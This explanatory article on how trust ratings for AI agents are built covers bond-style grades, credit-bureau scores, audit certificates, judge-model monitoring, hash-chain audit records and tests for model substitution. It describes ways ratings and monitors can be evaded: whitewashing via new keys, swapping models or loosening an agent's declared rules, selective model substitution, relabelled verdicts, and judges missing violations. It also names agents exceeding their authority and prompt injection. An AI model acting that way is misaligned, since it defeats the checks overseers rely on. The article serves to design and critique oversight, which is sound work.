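# How trust ratings for AI agents are built and what they can certify

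## What an agent trust rating is and where its letter grades come from

A trust rating for an AI agent is a published score or grade that summarises evidence about how the agent behaves. An AI agent is a language model given instructions, tools and permissions so that it can take actions, such as placing an order, editing a database or sending a payment, as well as answer questions. The rating is used to decide whether to give an unfamiliar agent a task or access to a system. The decision may be made by a business buying services, a marketplace admitting outside sellers, or another agent delegating work with no human watching. In 2026 several companies began to publish such ratings, or plans for them, and some took their letter grades from the bond market, with AAA at the top and CCC or D at the bottom.

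Large American banks were facing a version of this decision in October 2026. Biometric Update, in *Socure launches Agent Intelligence to verify who's behind AI agents*, relayed an Axios report that the banks were finding third-party agents inside customer accounts. Most of these agents used the customer's own password with the customer's permission, so the bank could not tell the agent from the customer. Morgan Stanley began blocking them. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them, and most institutions were moving towards read-only access. Executives conceded that they needed a middle ground but did not describe one. To admit some agents and refuse others, a bank needs evidence about each one, in a form it can act on while the agent waits.

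### Ratings, certificates, benchmarks and reputations

A rating is a graded opinion that its issuer keeps under review. Issuers usually build one from separately scored components, such as the share of an agent's checks that passed.

A certificate is pass or fail. An auditor checks a product against a list of requirements, and a vendor that barely meets them gets the same certificate as one that meets them easily. A benchmark score records how an agent performed on a fixed set of tasks in one test run, so it does not reflect later changes to the agent. Reputation consists of the opinions of past counterparties, like the star ratings on a seller's page.

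An issuer can use all of this in a rating. iAgentFi plans to do so as a ratings bureau for agents that hold cryptocurrency. Its web page *A credit bureau for autonomous agents* lists public benchmarks as evidence for one component of the rating and counterparty feedback from ERC-8004 as evidence for another. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, gives agents a portable identity and a registry of reviews, which iAgentFi intends to filter for fakes before using them. The terms "rating" and "reputation" also overlap. Mnemom, a company whose software inspects agents' reasoning as they work and grades them on the results, sells a "Trust Rating", but the tool for looking one up is called get_reputation, according to Glama's software listing *Mnemom*.

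### The case for a short signal

Proponents of trust ratings start from the point that buyers can find out little about an agent's safety. The Biometric Update article *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* summarises the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Only four of the 30 had formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no data from third-party testing. Leon Staufer, lead author of the Cambridge update, said that many developers document the underlying language model but disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent itself.

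Alex Garden, one of Mnemom's builders, argues in *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents* that even if an operator logs everything its agent does, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor applied its own rules correctly or whether someone deleted unfavorable entries. He wants a signed record that outsiders can check, accompanied by a grade.

Trust ratings reduce an agent's record to a grade partly so that software can act on it quickly. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) describes how a system might accept every request from agents above a threshold score and send the rest to a human, or offer fewer permissions as the score falls. Software can apply such a rule to a number in milliseconds, which it cannot do with a long audit report. In *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, the credit bureau Experian promotes scores to merchants for similar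 decisions, such as approving known-good agents and challenging or blocking those they cannot verify. Mnemom's registry entry, *Mnemom*, advertises a "go/no-go trust briefing" for agents that are about to delegate to other agents.

Proponents also want ratings to carry over from one marketplace to another. An agent that has behaved well for a year on one marketplace has no record on the next, which has to repeat checks already done elsewhere. Mnemom calls its rating a "portable reliability signal". iAgentFi argues from history that "every financial economy that scales builds a credit bureau". It also points out that ERC-8004 standardised how to post and query agents' scores but left open who does the scoring.

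Most of this case comes from people who sell scores or want others to adopt their format. The disclosure figures are more reliable because university researchers collected them, but they support a demand for more evidence about agents and do not settle whether a single letter is the right way to present it. Some proponents are themselves cautious about relying on a single rating. The identity-verification company Socure returns its composite score with the three scores behind it (identity, authorisation and risk) so that customers can choose which to act on, according to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026). Hood likewise recommends that issuers publish the components of a composite score alongside it.

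### How bond ratings work

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. Buyers seldom know the borrower well, and they want to know whether they will be repaid. John Moody devised the first bond ratings more than a century ago to answer that question, and the agency he founded still uses his letter grades.

In *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023), Moody's defines its ratings as "forward-looking opinions of the relative credit risks" of financial obligations. Credit risk here includes both the risk that a borrower may not meet its contractual obligations as they come due and the loss that investors should expect if that happens. Moody's considers both the borrower's ability to pay and its willingness to do so.

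Moody's long-term scale has nine grades: Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa, Ca and C. Aaa marks the lowest credit risk. Ca means that a borrower is probably in default or very near it, and C means that it has typically defaulted already. Numbers from 1 to 3 subdivide most grades. Investors call grades from Baa upwards investment grade and those from Ba downwards speculative grade, or junk. Many funds may hold only investment-grade bonds. S&P and Fitch, the other two large agencies, use much the same scale but write it as AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and so on down to D. The agent schemes copied this lettering.

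Every grade on the scale refers to default, which is a defined event. Morningstar DBRS's *Product Guide* (2024) describes the risk of default as the risk that an issuer will fail to satisfy its obligations under the terms of the debt. Whether a default occurred depends on whether the issuer made the payment its contract required on the date it was due.

Analysts study the borrower's business and finances under a published methodology, and a rating committee then decides the grade so that no single analyst can set it. After publication, the agency continues to monitor the borrower, which the industry calls surveillance. It may attach an outlook or trend that shows where the grade is likely to go, and it places the rating under review when something important changes. The review can end in an affirmation, an upgrade or a downgrade, and the agency can also withdraw a rating. Morningstar DBRS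 sells a separate product, the point-in-time rating, which holds only for the date of the committee meeting and which the agency typically does not monitor afterwards. The separate name suggests that monitoring is a large part of an ordinary rating's value.

The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS writes that its ratings are opinions on relative measures of risk and do not predict any specific probability of default. It also does not assert that two borrowers in the same category are of exactly the same quality. An AA borrower therefore ranks above an A borrower in the agency's judgement, but a reader who wants to know how often AA borrowers default has to look at the default statistics, which agencies compile separately.

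### What the agent schemes borrowed

Mnemom borrowed its letter grades from credit ratings. According to TAAFT's software directory entry *Mnemom* (2026), the company introduced its scores in February 2026 on a scale from AAA to CCC, computed from five weighted components. Glama's later listing gives a wider range, AAA to D, plus NR (not rated). Software, rather than a committee, recalculates the grade every six hours from the record of the agent's activity, and the result is public unless the agent's owner opts out.

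iAgentFi copied the institution as well. Its scale has seven steps, each with a label: AAA is Prime, AA Institutional, A Investment, BBB Acceptable, BB Speculative, B High Risk and D Distressed. A committee is to decide every rating action, publish its reasons, and downgrade paying clients when the methodology demands it. The agent's developer or operator pays the fee and readers pay nothing, as at the large bond agencies. To show what a rating would look like, iAgentFi published a specimen for an invented agent that invests cryptocurrency for yield. The agent gets AA for the safety of its funds, A for capability, A for its track record and BBB for its exposure to other parties. The overall grade is A with a stable outlook, and the rationale blames heavy dependence on a few "oracles", the services that feed outside data to a blockchain, for keeping it below AA. iAgentFi calls itself a credit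 bureau, but almost everything in this design comes from the bond agency.

The bond agency gives its reader a comparison by someone who has studied the field, and a warning if the opinion changes. A consumer credit bureau instead provides the record that many other people already hold on a stranger. Experian, Equifax and TransUnion collect payment histories from lenders and public records. A formula, rather than a committee, turns each borrower's file into a number, which ranges from 300 to 850 for FICO, the best-known American score.

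Chris Hood's specification applies this pattern to AGTP, a proposed network protocol for agents. A permanent identifier would take the place of a person's social security number, signed records of what the agent did would replace payment histories, and a decision on how much authority to allow would replace the lender's decision on a loan. Several providers could score the same agent differently, as bureaus do with people, and whoever relies on the score would choose which provider to believe. Hood fixes the format, a number from 0.0 to 1.0 with a signature and a time stamp, and suggests starting agents with no history near the middle. A separate tier records how well the agent's identity has been verified. He leaves the formula to each provider, as the bureaus leave theirs to FICO, and invites the existing bureaus to become providers.

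Experian announced a registry in April 2026 that maintains scores for agents based on their behaviour and other risk signals, and links each agent to a verified person and device. Socure's score also draws on the histories of the person the agent acts for and of the agent's operator. The schemes that use numbers have no agreed range. MnemoPay, a software kit for agents that handle money, uses 300 to 850 and tells developers that the number is neither a FICO score nor a consumer credit report. It is unrelated to Mnemom, as far as its documentation shows. A toolkit documented in Microsoft's *Advanced trust and behavior* scores agents from 0 to 1,000 and adds named tiers such as "trusted" and "verified partner".

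Audit certificates for agents came before either of the financial models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 and presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an outside auditor's report on a software supplier's general controls, which business customers routinely request. AIUC-1 adds risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, where hostile text in a document or web page hijacks the agent's instructions. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has followed compliance schemes for years, counts more than 50 controls, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The certificate covers less than a rating does and is easier to check. It means that an auditor collected evidence on listed controls, for an agent that the vendor chose, in a given year. Zeltser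 treats such a report as useful evidence that somebody tested those controls. He also thinks that new certifications begin as claims and earn credibility over several cycles of scrutiny, and that AIUC-1 is at the start of that process.

### What is in use

| Scheme | Model | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemom Trust Rating | Bond agency | AAA to CCC at release, later AAA to D | In use; TAAFT dates the release to 24 February 2026 |
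| iAgentFi | Bond agency | AAA to D | Specimen only as of June 2026; first ratings planned for the third quarter |
| AGTP-TRUST | Credit bureau | 0.0 to 1.0 | Draft; version 03 dated 30 October 2026, expires 3 May 2027 |
| Experian Agent Trust | Credit bureau | Continuously updated score | Announced April 2026 |
| Socure Agent TrustScore | Credit bureau | Composite with three separate parts | Beta since 27 October 2026 |
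| MnemoPay | Credit bureau | 300 to 850 | Published software kit |
| AIUC-1 | Audit certificate | Certified or not | Open to vendors since 2025 |

AGTP-TRUST is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Individuals can submit such drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed. No working group has backed Hood's draft, and he calls its method of computation a placeholder. The comparison with credit bureaus first appeared in the June version, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026).

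Press announcements also come before products are ready. The Paypers' *Experian launches Agent Trust for agentic commerce* ends by noting that the framework was still in development, with no date for commercial release.

Garden, Mnemom's maker, claims that everything he describes is deployed. Glama, which tests the servers it lists, partly supports this. It recorded Mnemom's server as healthy, with 99.9% uptime over 75 days. This shows that the service responds to requests for grades, but not whether the grades are any good. It is also weak evidence of how many people use the service, and the connector's public code repository had only one star.

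## Deciding which agent and which failures the rating covers

Anyone building a trust rating must first write out the claim behind the grade: that a specific agent, in a specific configuration, will commit a specific failure event no more often than a stated rate, in a given kind of work, over a given rating period. A failure event is the defined kind of misconduct or error whose likelihood the rating expresses. The rating period is the length of time, or the number of tasks, that the claim covers.

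"This agent is trustworthy" fills in only the first of those blanks, and vaguely. Nothing that the agent does later could prove it wrong.

Existing schemes use similar terms but rate different things. AgentVault, a directory of agents for Indian businesses, publishes a Trust Score from 0 to 100. According to its *Trust Score Methodology*, the score measures how transparent, credible and compliance-aware the agent's maker appears from public information, such as pricing and documentation. Toryx AI rates an agent's outputs at one moment and calls the result a deliberate snapshot. Mnemom rates what an agent has done over time, regardless of who built it. One agent could therefore do well on one of these ratings and badly on another without either being wrong.

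### What has to stay the same

A company that sells a bond still owes the money after replacing its managers and products, because the law treats it as the same debtor. An agent's behavior comes from a set of parts, most of which its operator can change in an afternoon, and no comparable rule determines whether it is still the same agent afterward.

Take a shop's refund agent that may not pay more than $500 without a manager's approval. Six things affect whether it keeps to that limit:

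- **Base model and version.** A new version may give way more easily to an insistent customer.
- **Instructions.** Deleting one sentence can remove the limit altogether.
- **Tools.** One payment tool accepts any amount, while another rejects anything above $500.
- **Permissions.** An agent that can edit order records could also mark a refund as approved.
- **Memory.** An agent that keeps notes between cases may carry an old approval over to a new customer.
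- **Operator.** The shop decides who approves large refunds and how fast they answer. Another shop running the same software has, for rating purposes, another agent.

An issuer that treated every corrected typo as a new agent would never gather enough history to rate one, while an issuer that ignored changes would be rating one system on another's record. Several software projects avoid both problems by giving each agent a lasting identity and numbering its versions under it. The identity framework of AGNTCY, a project for connecting agents, gives each agent one ID and a separate "badge" for each software version or patched release. Agentic-community's *agent versioning* describes a system that identifies an agent by its owner and name, and adds a version with each edit instead of overwriting the last. Collibra's *AI trust score* documentation also lists agents and agent versions as separate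 items. An issuer can rate the version and show the agent's longer history beside the rating.

The issuer still has to decide which changes make a new version. NVIDIA's *Struct Agent Identity*, designed for looking up policies and grouping activity data rather than for ratings, treats two agents as the same type if they share an agent ID, template version, toolset fingerprint, model family and customer account. It has no field for memory, and the documentation's example gives the model family only as "claude", so moving from one Claude model to the next would not count as a change. The token format described in *layer 1 identity* is stricter. It puts a fingerprint of the agent's policy document into the agent's credentials, which stop working when the policy changes. An issuer could similarly suspend a grade when the policy changes, until it re-rates the agent.

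### What Mnemom's identity rule leaves open

Mnemom identifies an agent by a hash, a fingerprint that a standard function computes from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text produces a different hash. According to Glama's *Is It Trust Ready*, a listing of Mnemom's tools, the text is an API key joined to the agent's name, or the key alone if the agent has no name. An API key is a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. Mnemom's gateway recomputes the hash on every request and uses it to find the agent's record.

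The hash does not include the model or the instructions. An operator who keeps the key and the name could move the agent to a cheaper model or rewrite its instructions without changing the hash. Under this rule alone, the altered agent would keep the old grade. A new key, however, gives even an unchanged agent a new hash, which an operator might use to escape a bad track record, a trick known as whitewashing. The record does include a field for tracing changes of key, so Mnemom may be able to link the old hash to the new one.

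As a partial safeguard, Mnemom's agent record includes a setting for how to respond to drift, a change in an agent's behaviour from its own earlier record. The default is "flag". Drift detection could catch a new model that behaves differently in everyday work. It would probably miss one that handles ordinary refunds just as the old one did and differs only when a customer forges a manager's approval, which is the sort of case a buyer most wants the rating to cover.

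The other two published checks, both tools listed in Mnemom's registry entry, would still pass after a change of model. One confirms who holds the agent's key, which would stay the same. The other proves that the rating comes from an unbroken chain of checkpoints, the recorded inspections of the agent's reasoning or actions, and the new model's checkpoints would extend that chain.

The standard of conduct can change as well. Mnemom judges an agent against its "alignment card", a declaration of the agent's values, and the registry entry lists a tool for replacing the card. If the new card is more lenient, the agent could pass more checks without behaving better. Ownership can also change. Glama notes that an owner who claims an agent again keeps the original claim date but can file the agent under a different organisation.

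Neither of Glama's two listings shows a named field for the version of the model or instructions. Mnemom may record these versions elsewhere, or have safeguards that the listings omit. But a buyer who looks up a grade should be able to see how much of the underlying record comes from the current version, and these fields do not show that.

### Whether outsiders can detect a change of model

An honest operator may not know which model it is running either. Many operators rent a model from a provider that returns text and bills for the model by name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines "model substitution", in which the provider secretly serves a cheaper model. The provider might use the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 405-billion one, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

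There is some evidence that services substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide access to official models. Fingerprint tests try to identify a model from its answers, and 45.83% of those in the audit failed to confirm the advertised model. Performance differed from the official service by as much as 47.21%. These services operate outside official channels, so the figures do not show how often mainstream providers substitute models.

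Model substitution is hard to detect from the outside because providers can cheat selectively. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use the genuine model for most requests and a different one for the rest.

*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a method designed for that kind of partial substitution. The auditor sends ordinary prompts, collects the answers and scores each one with a genuine copy of the claimed model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the auditor calculates its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the genuine model gave it, and subtracts the average surprise under the model's probabilities at that point. The auditor then adds up these differences over the answer and divides by their standard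 deviation to get a score, z, which is near zero for a typical answer and high for one that the genuine model would be unlikely to write.

Honest providers also vary, mainly in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. To remove shifts that affect every answer, the auditor finds the temperature at which the sum of the whole batch's z scores is closest to zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest providers would normally produce.

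In TokenRhythm's own tests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in provider fees.

The method's failures matter more for ratings. In one setting, an older release, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 10% of requests in place of Qwen3.8-27B. The older model's answers came from its developer's own platform under ordinary user settings, and the method's detection rate was 0%, even with 400 requests. The rate rose only to 7% when the older model answered a quarter of 200 requests. When another host served the same older release, the detection rate for a 10% substitution was 69%, so the result depends on how a provider serves the model as well as on the model itself. A complete switch would leave more odd answers to find, but the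 published results stop at 25% substitution. Moving between neighbouring releases is also a routine change for an operator.

To use this method, auditors need the claimed model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which developers of closed models do not release. API-TAIL also counts a provider's hidden default instructions as honest variation, because its purpose is to identify the model. For a rating, however, different instructions can mean a different agent.

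*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments, hardware that can prove which software it is running, as a more reliable way to verify the model, but providers would have to adopt them. Without such proof, an issuer should state that it relied on the operator's declaration of the model version.

### Who the agent is and how it behaves

Even perfect proof of an agent's identity does not show a buyer how the agent behaves. Chris Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft uses a tier for identity and a separate score for behaviour.

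| Tier | Proof of identity | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Verified | A web domain, a public log entry, or a domain plus a blockchain address | Eligible for the full range, including payments and delegation |
| 2, Org-Asserted | None; the registrant only names an organisation | Look up documents and knowledge, unless it also has an AGTP certificate |
| 3, Experimental | None | Development and testing only |

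Hood treats three routes to Tier 1 as equally strong. In the first, the registrant shows that it controls a domain's DNS entry. In the second, the platform that registers the agent adds the agent's registration document to a transparency log and keeps proof of the entry, which others can check without relying on a domain. The third combines proof of domain control with a signature from a blockchain address.

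A tier number is not proof by itself, because the server must use the tier an operator declares in the agent's identity document, even if the registration record gives a different one. A careful buyer would check the domain or log entry directly, as Hood requires before an agent joins a group reserved for Tier 1.

A score of 0.0 means the agent has proved untrustworthy, 0.5 means there is too little evidence to judge, and 1.0 means the evidence is complete and favourable on every dimension. Hood names five dimensions: provenance (how well the agent's identity is established), attestation (proof of the environment it runs in), behavioural history, reputation among other agents, and compliance with policy. He leaves users of the score to decide what the values in between mean.

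Hood deliberately leaves the formula to each provider, so a score of 0.78 doesn't correspond to a particular failure rate unless the provider publishes a claim about what the score means.

Hood gives the examples of a Tier 1 agent that scores 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent that scores 0.85. A well-known retailer might prove beyond doubt that it runs an agent that keeps overspending, while an agent from an unverified developer behaves well for a year. Proof of identity lets a buyer confirm that a record belongs to the agent in front of them and gives them someone to complain to. To judge how likely they are to need to complain, they have to look at the agent's conduct. Microsoft's specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* makes the same separation, covering an agent's cryptographic identity and accountable sponsor in one part and its behavioural score in another.

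Hood's separation is incomplete because the score can include provenance as one of its dimensions. In his sample record, the agent scores 0.95 for provenance, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.78 overall. For a buyer who cares only about conduct, the relevant figure is the 0.70 for behavioural history.

Users must treat a score without a time stamp as missing. Hood suggests a maximum score age for each type of action, from 24 hours for reading information down to 30 seconds for a purchase. Under these limits, most of Mnemom's six-hourly grades would be too old for purchases. But even a recent time stamp shows only when the provider calculated the score. The evidence may be older, and the issuer has to set separately how far into the future the rating applies.

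### Choosing the failure events

AGTP already gives providers some events to count, including scope violations, where an agent exceeds its authority, and budget overruns. Each has its own numeric code, so software can tally them. Hood's list of open items still includes how to turn the tallies into a score for behavioural history.

Those events are breaches of limits set for the agent, and an agent can respect every limit and still treat customers badly. Issuers therefore need to ask whom each failure harms as well as how serious it is. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking risks event by event. Its hypothetical example is an agent that makes phone calls for its user. Each event gets a row in a table, with columns for matters such as privacy and auditability, and the analyst sets a risk level based on which columns are ticked.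 The framework is conceptual and gives no failure rates, but judging severity event by event suits a rating because the same agent can commit both trivial and grave failures.

For the refund agent, a first list might look like this:

| Failure event | Who is harmed | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Pays more than $500 without approval | Operator | High |
| Refuses a refund that the customer is owed | User | Medium |
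| Sends one customer's bank details to another | Third party | Very high |
| Takes two days longer than promised | User | Low |

An operator would probably choose the first row, since it bears that loss. (AIUC-1 has a similar issue, because the vendor chooses which agent to certify.) Customers would choose differently, and the person whose bank details leaked may never have dealt with the agent. Adding the four events together would not help any of them, because a hundred late refunds would outweigh a serious leak. Making a separate claim for each serious event is better.

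The issuer should also count events without first deciding who was to blame. Mo and Kang's team describe ways of assigning responsibility that depend on what a party knew or could have foreseen. Courts and insurers may need those answers, but if the issuer waited for them, operators would have a reason to dispute every bad result. Bond agencies can recognise a default from a missed payment, whatever the borrower's excuse, and the issuer can likewise count any refund above the limit as a failure.

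### A poor claim and a testable one

"Our refund agent is trustworthy and respects spending limits" would be a poor claim because it leaves out the agent's version, the dollar limit, what counts as approval, how often the agent may fail, and how long the promise holds. If the agent paid out $900 tomorrow, the shop could call it a rare mistake and repeat the claim.

A testable version is longer:

> Release 7 of the shop's refund agent will pay more than $500 on one order without a manager's prior approval in no more than 1 in 10,000 refund requests. Release 7 means the agent with the operator, model version, instructions, tools, permissions and memory settings listed in its release record. The claim covers requests from retail customers by online chat, including customers who try to deceive the agent. It holds for 90 days, or until the shop changes anything in the release record.

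The limit applies to the whole order because an agent could otherwise make two payments of $300 and stay within the rules. Approval has to come before the payment so that a manager cannot make a violation look compliant by approving it later. The claim includes dishonest customers because a rate measured only on honest ones would give the shop little information about fraud.

An agent's failure rate can depend heavily on the kind of work it does. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 1% of the requests that exceed $500. At a clothes shop where one request in a hundred is that large, it fails once in 10,000 requests and just meets the claim. At a furniture shop where half the requests are that large, the same agent fails 50 times in 10,000. If the furniture shop relied on a grade earned at the clothes shop, it would expect far fewer failures than it got.

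The rating should give the expected number of tasks as well as the dates, because the number of failures it allows depends on volume. A shop with 200 requests a day handles 18,000 in 90 days, and the claim allows about two failures among them. A shop with 20,000 requests a day could publish the same grade with about 180 failures.

The claim covers only money that leaves the shop. If the payment tool blocks anything above $500, the agent could attempt a larger improper refund every day and still pass. That is acceptable if the buyer wants to rate the agent together with that tool. Someone planning to use the agent with a different payment tool would need a claim about attempted refunds.

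Under the testable claim, a $501 refund and a $50,000 refund are equal failures, and a smaller refund sent to the wrong person doesn't count as a failure at all. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the claim, so the shop's customers would want a second claim about how often the agent refuses refunds they are owed.

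## Collecting evidence of how the agent behaves

To check the claim about Release 7 of the refund agent, an issuer needs the number of refund requests the agent handled and the number of orders on which it paid more than $500 without a manager's prior approval. The issuer can draw on six kinds of evidence, one of which comes from a judge model, a language model that decides whether an agent broke a rule.

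| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Who could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | Conduct in chosen situations, including rare ones | How often those situations arise in real work | The tester who picks the tasks, or a developer who tunes the agent to them |
| Production logs | Payments, messages and tool calls in real work | What the right action would have been | The operator, who usually keeps the logs |
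| Judge model's verdicts | Steps that appear to break a written rule | Violations that the judge overlooks | Whoever writes the rules, picks the judge or supplies text that it reads |
| Human audit | Hard cases, read in context | Nearly everything outside the sample | Whoever selects the sample |
| Counterparty feedback | Results that customers notice | Harm to third parties, and errors in the customer's favour | Reviewers with something to gain |
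| Developer documents | Design, safeguards and reported test results | Whatever the developer left out | The developer |

For the refund agent, production logs give the most direct evidence of the failure event. If the payment log shows $900 leaving the shop and the approval log has no earlier entry for that order, the agent failed, and nobody has to interpret its conduct. Logs help less with the second claim, about refusing refunds that customers are owed, because they record the refusal but not what the customer was entitled to. Someone has to read the case to find that out.

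Operators can also leave things out of logs they keep themselves. An issuer could reduce this risk by getting payment records from the payment processor instead of the shop.

Controlled tests supply cases that rarely occur in real work. A shop might see one forged approval a month, while a tester can stage a thousand in a day. But the tests only measure how often the agent fails when it receives a forgery. Because the claim is about refund requests in general, the issuer also needs production data on how often forgeries arrive, as it does for requests above $500.

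Customer feedback would miss this failure almost completely, even if every review were honest. A customer who receives $900 they weren't owed has little reason to complain. Feedback is more useful for detecting refusals and delays.

*EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes rules for turning such evidence into ratings of an agent's ethical conduct. Under these rules, raters judge the agent by what it did, not by what it said it would do. They record what the agent was authorized to do, what it attempted and which permissions it used, and attach a short note on the evidence to each rating. When the evidence is insufficient, they record the uncertainty instead of treating a completed task as a sign of good conduct. Pallikala and Hariprasad have not yet applied the framework to real agents, but an issuer could adopt these rules without the rest of it.

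### What developers publish

An issuer that relied on developers' documents would often have very little information to work with. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 items of information on each of 30 prominent agents. Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 fields.

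Enterprise agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of these fields empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products with tools. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

Four agents have their own safety document, a system card in which the developer reports its tests and the risks it found. They are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues name all four in their findings but count only two in one of their case studies. They found documented third-party testing for three agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex.

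Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers risk false assurance if they rely only on documents about the underlying model. Responsibility is divided, for example, when businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will do with Breeze, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested Breeze's security but does not give the method or the results.

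The AI Agent Index measures what developers disclose about their agents, not how safe the agents are. The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents' conduct. "None found" means that they found no information, so the developer may still have run private tests. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies made substantive comments. The entries describe the agents as of 31 December 2025, according to the Index's *Further Details*. The selection also favours large developers and popular products, so the figures may not hold for the small operators whose agents a stranger would most want rated.

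### From an alignment card to a verdict

Mnemom avoids the shortage of documents by collecting its own evidence while the agent works. The operator first declares what the agent may and may not do in an alignment card. In Garden's example, a customer-support agent may read tickets, draft responses and pass cases to a human. It may not issue refunds or open payment data, and it must escalate any billing request over 500. The card also lists values such as accuracy and privacy.

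The operator then routes the agent's traffic through Mnemom's gateway. The gateway copies each response from the underlying model as it arrives and extracts the reasoning trace, the text that some models produce while working towards an answer. It sends the trace to the judge model. According to Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* (2026), the judge also receives a summary of the card, the hard limits and concerns it should look for, and recent checkpoints from the same session. In the sample record, the judge is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with a response time of about 1.8 seconds.

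The judge lists any concerns it finds, with a category and severity for each, and a short program applies fixed rules to that list to choose one of three verdicts. "Clear" lets the agent proceed, "review needed" produces a warning or a pause, and "boundary violation" calls for a block. Mnemom applies the verdict between the agent's turns and does not interrupt a response that has already begun.

In Garden's sample violation, the judge reports that the agent "considered" using a payments service that its card forbids. Considering a forbidden payment is not a failure event under the refund claim. An agent that thinks of paying $900, sees that it needs approval and asks a manager has done what the shop wants. Mnemom's operators may well want an early warning of such thoughts, but a rating should not present a count of those warnings as a count of bad payments.

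One component of the rating is the share of scored checkpoints that pass, but some checkpoints are never scored. According to Glama's listing, Mnemom sorts checkpoints into four groups: analysed, synthetic, quarantined, and those with insufficient reasoning to judge. Only the analysed group counts towards the score. Mnemom includes the breakdown with the rating, and a buyer should look at it. If Mnemom analysed 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 checkpoints, the grade describes a tenth of the record.

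### What the cryptography proves

Once Mnemom has a verdict, it adds evidence meant to let outsiders check its record-keeping. Garden describes four layers of this evidence in *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*. The account is Mnemom's own, although the company has published the code.

First, Mnemom signs the checkpoint with a secret key and publishes the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this verdict and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is correct.

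The checkpoint also contains a hash of the previous one, which links the session's checkpoints into a chain. *AIVS* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft on audit records, defines a hash chain in much the same way. Anyone who edits or reorders an old checkpoint breaks the later links. An outsider could recalculate the hashes but could not produce new signatures. Mnemom has the signing key, so it could in principle rebuild a whole chain and sign it again. Somebody outside the company would need an earlier copy to detect that.

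The third layer, a Merkle tree, makes deletions detectable. It combines the hashes of all of an agent's checkpoints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. Mnemom can prove that a checkpoint is among 1,000 by supplying only about ten hashes. If someone deletes a checkpoint, the root changes and the old proofs stop working. Garden concedes that Mnemom itself publishes the root, and that a compromised operator could publish a different one. He suggests recording the root on a blockchain in future. The tree covers only the checkpoints Mnemom put into it, so it cannot show that a checkpoint exists for everything the agent did.

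The last layer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a program ran correctly without revealing its inputs. Here it shows that the verdict follows from the judge's concerns under the rules that turn concerns into verdicts. Mnemom generates a proof for every verdict of a boundary violation and for a random 10% of other verdicts, which it selects after the analysis is complete. If Mnemom draws the sample honestly and an insider relabels one violation as "clear", the sample has a 10% chance of including it. With 20 relabelled violations, the chance of catching at least one is about 88%.

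Garden acknowledges that none of this proves the judge was right. The judge can miss a violation, misjudge its severity or report one that did not happen. If it reads the trace behind an improper $900 refund and lists no concerns, the rules correctly produce "clear", and all four layers confirm that the record is accurate even though the verdict is wrong. Garden defends the choice on cost, estimating that a proof of the rules costs about half a cent, while proving a large model's full computation costs $1,000 or more. Even the more expensive proof would show only that the judge model produced its answer, not that the answer was right.

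The certificate also contains a hash of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. This protects the operator's data, but a buyer cannot read the trace and form a second opinion. An auditor who gets the original from the operator can at least confirm that it matches the hash.

According to Mnemom's registry entry, the tool for confirming the chain points to a signed certificate but does not check the signature when it runs. Buyers have to check the signature themselves if they don't want to rely on Mnemom's word.

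### What judge errors do to a pass rate

When violations are rare, even a fairly good judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of 10,000 checkpoints contain violations, a judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean checkpoints would raise 80 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
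| Clean checkpoints | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

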